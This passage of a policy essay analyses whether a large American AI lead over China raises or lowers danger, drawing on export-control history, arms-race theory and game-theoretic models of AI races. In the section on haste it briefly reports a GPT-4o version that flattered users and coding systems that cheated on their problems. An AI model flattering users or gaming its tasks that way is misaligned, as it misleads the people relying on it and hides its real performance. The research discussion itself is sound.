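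His explanation exposes a gap in the argument. How much time a company has depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, which is usually another American company. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, Anthropic would still have only a few months to spare. And if one company pauses while the others carry on, its pause does not reduce the national lead.

A law could solve this problem by slowing all American companies together. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, reports that Amodei has asked Congress for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk nevertheless responded favourably to his call.

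No government appears to have committed to giving up part of a lead for safety. The White House has encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, but that does not in itself slow development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still describes a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and supports coordination with China only alongside firm export controls. A week later he said he would back a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). That condition is reasonable for someone who fears a Chinese lead, but accepting a pause on those terms is not a promise to give up part of an American lead.

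The goal announced in 2022, to keep the largest possible lead, creates a further difficulty. A leader can give up only the part of its lead that it does not need, and a state with that goal needs all of it. Aschenbrenner names a lead of about two years, and Anthropic names one of 12 to 24 months. Their argument justifies a lead of a certain size, as did the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned.

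### Would a winner still offer terms?

Aschenbrenner thinks that the United States and China cannot reach a stable agreement while the race is close. If a few months could be decisive, each would be tempted to cheat and fear that the other was cheating. He wants the United States to secure its victory first and then offer its adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on weapons. Anthropic also believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

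Rivals can accept limits without either of them losing. Aschenbrenner's example of stable arms control is the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals but each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He doubts that AI offers any such stable balance.

Recent diplomacy gives the argument only modest support. Sullivan told The Wire China in early 2026 that the two governments had needed a year, from November 2023 to November 2024, to agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which he called "the lowest of low hanging fruit". By his account, the controls had given the United States a huge advantage in compute, so the two governments were able to reach an agreement despite a large US lead, but even an easy one took a long time.

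It is also unclear why a winner would negotiate at all. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would want to avoid a tense standoff or a last desperate attack on its AI projects. That reason holds only while the loser can still do serious damage. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including by disarming them. A country with that advantage would no longer need anyone's consent, and its rivals could not enforce a promise to leave them alone. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone who held such power would struggle not to use it.

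The Trump administration has at least expressed an interest in agreeing terms with China. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy says that a "decent peace" is possible, favourable to Americans but acceptable to China. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that Washington cannot decide on China's behalf whether such a peace is acceptable. The statement is also too general to give Beijing much idea of what it would receive in return for accepting a weaker position.

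### Sullivan's defence of the policy

In the same interview, Sullivan explained what he had meant by "as large a lead as possible". Even before ChatGPT appeared, his team had believed that AI would transform almost everything and that compute would be central to it. They concluded that the United States should not simply sell China chips one generation behind its best. As in 2023, he denied that this was a broad effort to cut China off from technology and did not say how large a lead would be enough.

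Sullivan's main argument about safety is that the United States limited China's retaliation by keeping the yard small. This showed restraint, he said, and also let China know that the United States could do more if China hit back hard. China responded with restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, which he considered manageable. When Trump later imposed tariffs of 145 percent, Sullivan thinks China felt it had to respond heavily.

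The comparison suggests that how a state pursues a lead affects the reaction, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The tariffs affected far more of China's trade than the chip controls did. China could also retaliate powerfully through its control of rare earths, a vulnerability that Sullivan admits his own administration had been too slow to reduce. And a government can refrain from retaliating over trade yet still be alarmed enough to build up its own technology.

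In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025), who helped design the controls under Sullivan and later joined Anthropic, argued that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain and extend the American lead. Faster and wider controls might have produced a larger lead, but they would have weakened the signal of restraint that Sullivan's defence of the policy depends on.

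### When the four arguments hold together

For all four arguments to work at the same time, the rival has to see the gap and expect it to last for as long as the competition matters. The leader has to regard its lead as sufficient and have rules that make its own companies slow down together. It also has to offer terms while its rival can still refuse them.

Some of these conditions conflict. A leader that shows a rival how far behind it is may have to reveal things that help the rival catch up. A pause for safety may give a discouraged rival new hope unless the gap remains wide. An advantage large enough to deter every attack may also make the leader's promises worthless. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China would probably have less to fear from a lead limited to a size announced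 in advance, but a state that seeks the largest possible lead cannot offer that assurance.

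## How might a large lead make a rivalry more dangerous?

A large lead could make a rivalry more dangerous in four ways. The rival may be unable to tell the leader's civilian AI from its military AI. It may see no point at which the leader would be satisfied. The leader may try to hold the rival back as well as outpace it. And both sides may neglect safety because they are afraid of losing. Sceptics answer all four points by arguing that an expansionist rival would race whatever the leader did.

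### Civilian or military?

Jervis asked whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. In a 2025 Oxford thesis, Kot asks the same question about civilian and military uses of a dual-use technology. A government that cannot tell them apart may treat its neighbour's civilian technology as military and respond by building up its own technology, trying to undercut the neighbour's, or both.

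Earlier scholars looked for the source of the confusion in the technology itself. A general-purpose AI model, for example, is harder to classify than a system built for one task. Kot objects that this does not explain why Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington less than China's recent progress, and proposes that two features of a country also matter. One is how far private firms answer to the state, since a government that owns shares, controls credit or influences appointments can more easily push a company into military work. The other is how far civilian and military industry overlap, because technology sold to a civilian firm then has a shorter path to the army. (Taiwan is also a friend of the United States, which may be explanation enough.)

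China has a good deal of both. Its leaders have tried to link civilian industry and the armed forces since Mao's time. Hu Jintao proposed military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016. The policy opens military contracts to private companies and directs civilian technology, including AI, towards military needs. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, and found that private technology companies made up 61 percent of the known suppliers. But fusion is still incomplete. According to Chinese official sources, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016.

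Kot traces how American export controls changed as China did. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it had little need to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. That distinction began to matter after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, when Washington banned arms sales but wanted to keep the civilian trade. Under rules introduced in 1996, American firms could sell Chinese civilian buyers, without a licence, computers more than three times as powerful as the limit for military buyers. The distinction looked believable during China's market reforms, but much less so once Xi tightened his hold on private business and China adopted military-civil fusion.

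For the thesis, Kot also counted the entries on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that face special limits on buying American technology, and used a language model to sort the official reasons for each listing. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations listed for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712, accounting for about two-thirds of the growth in Chinese entries. The term "military-civil fusion" appears in the official reasons for 175 organisations. By April 2025 China had 1,065 entries of all kinds, almost as many as Russia, which was fighting a war in Ukraine. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185.

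These figures show that American officials cited military links more and more often, but not that blurred lines caused the controls, because hostility could have caused both. A government that already fears its rival will restrict trade and stop believing civilian labels. For example, the Declaration of London of 1909 sorted wartime cargo into military goods, dual-use goods and goods that ships could carry freely, but governments abandoned these categories as soon as the First World War began. The best test would compare two periods of equal hostility in which China's civilian and military sectors were separate to different degrees. Kot concedes that two such periods may not exist.

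Another problem is that the thesis measures American fear by the strictness of export controls, which the United States also imposes for other reasons. When it added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, it mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and it also wanted leverage in trade talks.

### The same test applied to the United States

Kot used mostly English-language sources to study how Americans see China, and offers only suggestions about how Chinese officials see the United States. But the same test is easy to apply in outline.

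The United States would look at least as alarming as China if judged by the overlap between its civilian and military industries. Its armed forces have recruited scientists from universities and companies since the Second World War. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into military service. The Pentagon also plans to link all the services' sensors in one network, where AI would identify targets and recommend weapons. American AI companies that once refused military work are increasingly embracing it. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defence industry whom Kot cites, judges that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. Chinese strategists have regarded the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

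The United States does better on the independence of its companies, which answer mainly to shareholders. But a Chinese official may not give it much credit for this, because Marxist theory denies that political and economic power are ever really separate. Kot leaves open how far that belief influences policy.

An official in Beijing who reasoned as Washington does would therefore count a lead in commercial models as a military lead, even though companies had trained those models to write software or answer customers' questions. Sullivan invited this reading when he argued for the largest possible lead and named military modernisation among the things that depend on chips.

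China's mixing of civilian and military industries alarms Washington, but it too began partly as a response to American superiority. Chinese officers studied the 1991 Gulf War closely and concluded that information technology would decide future wars. Chinese researchers later cited a count of more than 1,000 categories of industrial technology in the equipment used in that war, compared with roughly 160 in the Second World War. China's closed defence industry could not master so many, so the military turned to civilian firms. Aschenbrenner's essay uses the Gulf War to illustrate what a large technological lead can achieve, but the war also gave the weaker side a reason to combine its civilian and military industries, which later made that side harder to assess. There was a financial motive as well, since China's arms makers had been looking for civilian customers since the 1980s.

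People who think China has expansionist aims will find the symmetry unpersuasive. They see American suspicion as accurate and believe the blurred lines help China hide what it is doing. One of Kot's examples supports this view. In 2005 a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a supplier of military electronics, set up a joint venture with the American defence contractor Harris. The venture reportedly made military-grade communications equipment for Chinese and Russian users. The group appealed to foreign partners partly because it behaved much like an ordinary commercial company.

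### A goal with no stopping point

A rival that knew exactly what the leader's AI was for would still want to know how much more the leader intended to build. In Charles Glaser's theory of arms races, which he summarised for GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, a state deciding whether to build more should consider its own motives, its material position and what it knows about its adversary's motives. Its material position includes its power and how easy it is to defend. A country behind an ocean, or one with a secure nuclear force, can protect itself against a much richer opponent.

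A state can be right to join an arms race if staying out would be more dangerous. But Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a build-up that does not fit a state's circumstances leaves it less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely. He includes three large build-ups in this category: Germany's naval race with Britain before 1914, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision in the 1970s to put several warheads on each missile.

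In 2011 Glaser thought the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons gave both China and the United States a large defensive advantage, so each could protect its vital interests without matching everything the other did. He saw Taiwan as the main danger. If the defensive advantage still holds, then beyond some point a larger American lead adds little to American safety but continues to worry China. A government aiming for the largest possible lead will go past that point.

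The argument depends on defence keeping its advantage. A modest lead might not be enough if Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence could do to nuclear forces. Fearon doubts this, and if that doubt is justified, the case for an unlimited lead is much weaker. Glaser's test shows that the policy depends on this disagreement but does not settle it.

A leader that sets no stopping point also gives its rival more reason to think it wants dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese planners see a 30 percent chance that the United States wants to dominate them and a 70 percent chance that it wants only to be safe. They expect that a government seeking safety would stop at a fixed lead 80 percent of the time, and that one seeking dominance would do so 20 percent of the time. The planners should then lower their estimate of the chance that the United States wants dominance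 to about 10 percent if it sets a limit and keeps to it, and raise that estimate to about 63 percent if it refuses any limit.

The sliding scale offered this kind of evidence, because rivals could see that Washington was leaving some of its possible advantage unused even as American laboratories kept improving. An open-ended goal removes that evidence. The harm depends on what the rival expected. Planners who believed that every great power seeks as much strength as it can get would learn nothing from the refusal, and their estimate would stay at 30 percent.

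A leader may have honest reasons for not saying how large a lead it wants. Nobody knows what margin in AI would be safe, and a rival that knew the leader's target could plan around it. In *Fear factor*, Glaser (2024) summarises the standard advice for dealing with an expansionist rival as strengthening one's military advantages, showing resolve and adopting policies that weaken the adversary. Seeking a lead with no upper limit fits that advice, but it risks the spiral that Jervis described if the rival is acting out of fear.

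### Outrunning a rival and holding it back

How threatening a lead of a given size looks may depend on how the leader obtained it. Governments have many reasons to invest in their own laboratories, including economic growth and better medicine, so a rival that falls behind because of that investment cannot infer much about the leader's intentions. Refusing to sell chips to the rival costs the leader money and is mainly meant to deny the rival those chips, so the rival may see it as a sign of hostility.

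In the 1990s, American officials treated running faster than China and impeding it as alternatives. A group known as the "Run Faster" coalition argued for looser controls on sales to China. As Kot explains, these officials reasoned that other countries would sell China whatever American firms did not. American companies would then lose income, and the armed forces would suffer too because they increasingly relied on commercial technology. They wanted the United States to stay ahead by having the stronger industry. By 2022, the Biden administration wanted to do both.

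Scholars disagree on whether export controls are defensive or offensive. They protect a country's own technology, but they can also damage another country's industry. The export-control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, read the October 2022 rules as treating China's very ability to make advanced chips as a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use", which makes the rules easier to see as offensive. If Rasser and Wolf are right, China could reassure Washington only by doing without the ability to make advanced chips, not by promising to use them peacefully. One chip industry expert told The New York Times that five years earlier, such rules would have sounded like an act of war. American officials consistently denied wanting to hold back China's economy.

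Denying a rival technology also reduces the trade that gave each country something to lose. In 2020 about 18 percent of American exports to China, worth $22.6 billion, were dual-use goods subject to export controls, and almost 98 percent of those goods went without a licence. American firms needed the revenue and Chinese firms needed the technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that if the supply of AI chips splits into separate American and Chinese systems, the two governments may have less reason to negotiate. Each would also find it harder to track the other's compute. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a country that cannot buy them has less to lose if a war stops their production.

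Although trade restrained the two countries, China resented its dependence on foreign technology, and that dependence allowed the United States to hurt it with export controls. Kot expects that as the two industries separate, each government will have fewer ways to harm the other country's industry and will concentrate on strengthening its own. If so, the period of separation might be more dangerous than the period after it. And if the National Security Council was right that China was already replacing American technology, trade would soon have stopped restraining the two countries anyway.

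A leader that relied on speed alone might look less hostile, but it would lose the time for safety that Amodei hoped to gain from export controls.

### Haste

Brundage argues in *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster* that competition is already making AI companies less careful. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but around 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks to test one. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely used coding systems cheated on the problems they were supposed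 to solve.

Rushing to widen a lead also weakens security. RAND researchers found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers, so a country that rushes may lose much of its lead to theft.

This evidence is about companies, and the leading ones are mostly in the same country. Brundage's case for the danger between states rests on argument. As armed forces adopt AI, caution will put each at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are less cautious. One possible result is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other faster than people could understand or stop, and could start a war that neither government wanted.

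*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races: it may lose, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. Building very capable AI is quicker without regard for safety, so a race rewards those who neglect it. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. If several countries are competing, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

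They also suggest that a country losing ground could be tempted to let machines make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. This complicates the claim that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful, because the leader might become more careful while its rival became more reckless.

Rendall and his co-authors challenge that claim. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. But Rendall and his colleagues find that the Trump administration has announced a goal of dominance and shown little concern for whether humans would control superintelligence.

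However, some of the evidence in their paper complicates their argument. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that it is. They also see the sale of H200 chips as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. If so, the American lead has not yet produced the reckless race between governments that they fear. They warn that American talk of a race could still persuade China to join one.

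Governments have some reason to limit the danger even while they compete, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share methods for controlling AI in the same way. This would work best for methods that cause little delay. A rival would probably adopt those, but it has less reason to copy a precaution that delays its next model by six months.

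The reply about expansionist rivals is weaker for accidents than for other dangers. Such a rival might well cut corners whatever the leader did, and a leader that slowed down alone could give the advantage to someone less careful. But rushed work can cause an accident whether people hurried out of fear or greed, and the leader does not make one less likely by working faster.

### How could one tell fear from ambition?

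Jessica Chen Weiss and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington and Taiwan were doing too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) agree that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but they say the article's most important error is its claim that China, the United States and Taiwan are in a security dilemma.

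The two diagnoses lead to different expectations about how a rival will behave.

| Evidence | If the rival is mainly afraid | If the rival is mainly expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Its efforts speed up after the leader's moves and ease when the pressure does. | Its efforts begin earlier and keep their pace. |
| **Response to restraint** | It returns the restraint if it can do so safely. | It uses the time to catch up. |
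| **What it builds** | Replacements for imports, protected data centres and forces that can survive an attack. | Forces suited to seizing territory or coercing neighbours. |
| **Private discussions** | Officials worry about attack, blockade or loss of supplies. | Officials discuss what greater strength would let them take. |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe, but it can mislead. An expansionist state that loses its supply of chips will hurry to make its own, as a frightened one would. A frightened state may not relax when the leader loosens its controls if it expects them to return, and the American reversals of 2025 and 2026 gave China good reason to expect this.

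A rival's response to restraint is more informative, provided that showing restraint in return requires a real sacrifice. A state that wants only security can show this by giving up weapons it would otherwise have built. An expansionist state may do the same when it loses little by it, but will be less willing to give up the forces it needs for expansion. The leader has to take some risk to run this test, and the risk is smaller when defence has the advantage.

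Records of private discussions would be the most direct evidence, but historians often see them only decades later, and China's political system is especially closed. Kot notes that scholars have written much less about the domestic politics behind Chinese technology policy than about the politics behind American policy.

A state can also be both frightened and expansionist. China wants to bring Taiwan under its rule, which looks like expansion from Washington or Taipei. According to Glaser, China regards American protection of the island as a threat to its vital interests. Chinese leaders could want Taiwan and still fear what a much stronger United States might do with its AI. Deterring an attack on Taiwan would then be sensible but would not remove that fear.

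If states with no wish to expand, including friends of the United States, also start building their own chips and models because they distrust US control of the supply, then the lead can provoke a reaction even without ambition. If only hostile states react, the sceptics have a stronger case.

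## What do game theory and experiments say about the size of the gap?

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and several have modelled races for a dangerous technology. In their models, a competitor can usually go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the main danger is an accident that harms everyone rather than a war. A wide enough lead can make such a race safer. How wide the lead must be depends on how much the side behind stands to lose, which the leader's conduct may change.

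### How a gap buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, capability minus s, finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its chosen s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

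A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. We can derive the leader's safety in four steps.

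1. The leader chooses a safety level of s. To draw level, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. If it goes slightly lower, it wins.
2. A laggard that overtakes in this way has a project that succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.
3. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader's project succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard.
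4. The laggard therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A disaster would hurt the leader too, so it takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The table shows the result when enmity (e) is 0.5.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
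| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the laggard could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.1, which would be worth 0.1. Accepting defeat is worth half of 0.2, also 0.1, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

In this model, a gap of 1 is the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so the gap isn't measured in months or chip generations. If full precautions delayed a project by 20 months, a gap of 0.1 would be a two-month lead, and a leader facing an enmity of 0.5 would need a ten-month lead to take full precautions. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead leaves a margin for safety but a two-month lead does not.

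According to the formula, a larger lead improves safety only until the gap equals enmity. At that point the leader can already take every precaution, so a wider gap adds no further safety.

With more than two teams, the gap that matters, Δ, is the one between the top two, and extra teams tend to shrink it. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 70 percent with two teams and 85 percent with five. A wide American lead over China would therefore do little for safety while American companies remain close together, unless those companies mind losing to each other much less than they mind losing to China.

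### What if a wider gap also raises enmity?

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that a leader widens its gap from 0.1 to 0.15 by cutting off its rival's supply of chips. The rival used to think defeat was 25 percent as bad as a disaster and now thinks it is 60 percent as bad. The leader's safety falls from 0.4 (0.1/0.25) to 0.25 (0.15/0.6). Its lead has grown by half, but the chance of disaster has risen from 60 to 75 percent.

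A wider gap can still improve safety if the rival becomes only slightly more fearful as it falls behind. Safety here is the gap divided by enmity, so it falls only if enmity grows by a larger percentage than the gap. In the example, the gap grew by 50 percent, so safety would have improved if enmity had stayed below 0.375. The worst measures alarm a rival a great deal but add little to the lead. Declaring that no lead will ever be large enough could do this, since the declaration itself does not widen the gap.

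Enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, so a gap of 1 is enough for full safety however hostile the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues excluded competitors that would prefer a disaster to the other's victory.

A leader can also lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, and every company values the chosen causes as highly as winning, enmity is effectively halved. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the same gain as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner's proposal to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence could have a similar effect between countries if the rival believed the offer before the race ended.

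The payoff the loser expects is also central to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The country that finishes first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance, x, of less than one half of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

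A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

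The numbers in the next table are invented. Finishing first is worth 10, added risk lowers the payoff by 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of finishing first.

| | Finishing second is worth 4 | Finishing second is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither accelerates** | 7 each | 5.5 each |
| **One accelerates** | 6.5 for that country, 3.5 for the other | 5.75 for that country, 1.25 for the other |
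| **Both accelerate** | 5 each | 3.5 each |

In the left-hand column, a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, because 7 is more than 6.5. In the right-hand column, the same country will accelerate, because 5.75 is more than 5.5. The columns differ only in the value of second place. A leader that openly seeks dominance makes second place look worse, and so may rule out restraint where it was possible before. Restraint would also require some way to check that the other side was holding back.

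The two countries in the RAND model start from equal positions and have the same payoffs, so the model cannot show the effect of a lead. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs among the extensions that could change their results.

### When the rival is behind but still dangerous

In the two-team race above, the trailing team always loses, so its carelessness harms nobody. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) consider a race in which either country can cause the disaster.

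Both countries gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A country that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk, which gives both sides a reason to wait. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

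In one example, deploying a technology at the limit of a country's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while deploying one a step below that limit has a 1 percent chance. A country that is a step behind has to work at its limit to deploy the basic version, so it runs the 11 percent risk. If it is determined to deploy, catching up makes it less dangerous, because it can then deploy that version at a 1 percent risk.

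A less determined laggard waits. Its decision depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its basic technology will work. If the result is very low, neither side deploys until the technology is safe. If it is in a middle range, the laggard waits until it catches up and then both sides deploy, so a tie is riskier than a gap. If it is high, the laggard gambles while it is still behind, so a gap is riskier than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* says that a highly adversarial laggard close to the leader's level will "cut corners to gamble for advantage".

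A laggard that is far enough behind has little to gain from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-country model, includes a formula that shows how quickly the gain shrinks as the gap widens. A country that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 and gains ground in return. If technological uncertainty is set at 0.1 and the leader pauses, racing raises a laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent when it is 0.1 behind, but only from 0.7 to 2.9 percent when it is 0.5 behind. The more distant laggard would accept that loss of safety only if it dreaded defeat a great deal.

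These results suggest that a moderate lead over a hostile rival may be the most dangerous. The rival is then far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to win if it cuts corners. A country that starts level and seeks the largest possible lead has to pass through this stage, and may return to it if the rival begins to catch up.

A large lead alone does not make a rival give up, however. When Stafford and colleagues removed the risk-free level of knowledge from their model, a large gap was more dangerous than a small one if enmity was high and the laggard's weaker technology still worked well. It matters most whether a rival could win with what it has. A second-best AI model or a large number of older chips might be enough, so a lead of several generations would not necessarily discourage a rival.

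Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull further ahead. In their model, either could reduce the risk, but they warn against treating this result as general advice. They suggest that lowering enmity may work better. Enmity is the only factor in their model that never makes the race safer when it increases.

They also find that making the technology safer can raise the overall risk. When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither side deploys anything while one side is behind. If researchers reduce that chance to below about 17 percent, both sides deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. A leader that uses its lead to do safety research and shares the results may therefore encourage a cautious rival to take a risk it would otherwise avoid.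 This is less of a worry when enmity is high, because a hostile rival may already be willing to deploy.

### Does it help if the rival can see the gap?

The formula s = Δ/e assumes that both sides know how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, so a lead that the rival cannot see has no effect on the rival's choices. For example, if enmity (e) is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, whether its rival's capability is 0.4 or 0.9.

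Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the side with the higher score is more likely to win but doesn't always. How much the score matters depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. A side whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 percent if it is 6 and 99 percent if it is 50. In the original model decisiveness is infinite, so the higher score always wins.

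Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins. When luck matters more, a country gains less by cutting corners, so both sides take more care.

Information about a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer below that. This qualifies Kreps's argument that a clearer view of the balance would reduce the danger, because a clearer view would help most if the gap turned out to be wide or if luck still mattered a good deal.

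Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not see the real numbers, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers suggest that the Americans might have held back if Moscow had backed up its claims. That is hard to reconcile with their other example from 1957, the launch of the Sputnik satellite, which publicly proved a Soviet lead and made the United States speed up. They explain the difference by classing the satellite race as close, but neither government could have been sure of that at the time. A demonstration meant to discourage a rival may instead persuade it that the race is close.

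Secrecy also makes it harder for a leader to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies would pace the frontier, as Amodei has called for, without a government forcing them. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of that research. The companies can change speed at any time.

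If the risk is high enough, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The follower never pauses while it is behind. If the risk is low, both race. Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and keeping to the speed of safety research would halve this growth. Two companies that are level would then prefer the slower pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year.

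The leader in this model pauses out of self-interest, which gives some support to the hope that a leader will use its lead to be careful. But pausing lets the follower close the gap, which a government seeking the largest possible lead would not accept. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

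### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play a simulated AI race. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

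The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses in advance: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, they chose it 64 percent of the time.

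The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. They estimated how each extra step ahead of the opponent changed the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. A negative estimate means that players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead and more often when they were behind. The estimate depended heavily on what else the analysis included.

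| What the analysis included | Effect of one more step ahead (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' last choices, added separately | +0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | +0.065 | above 0.1 |
| Interactions between last choices and position | −0.238 | 0.113 |
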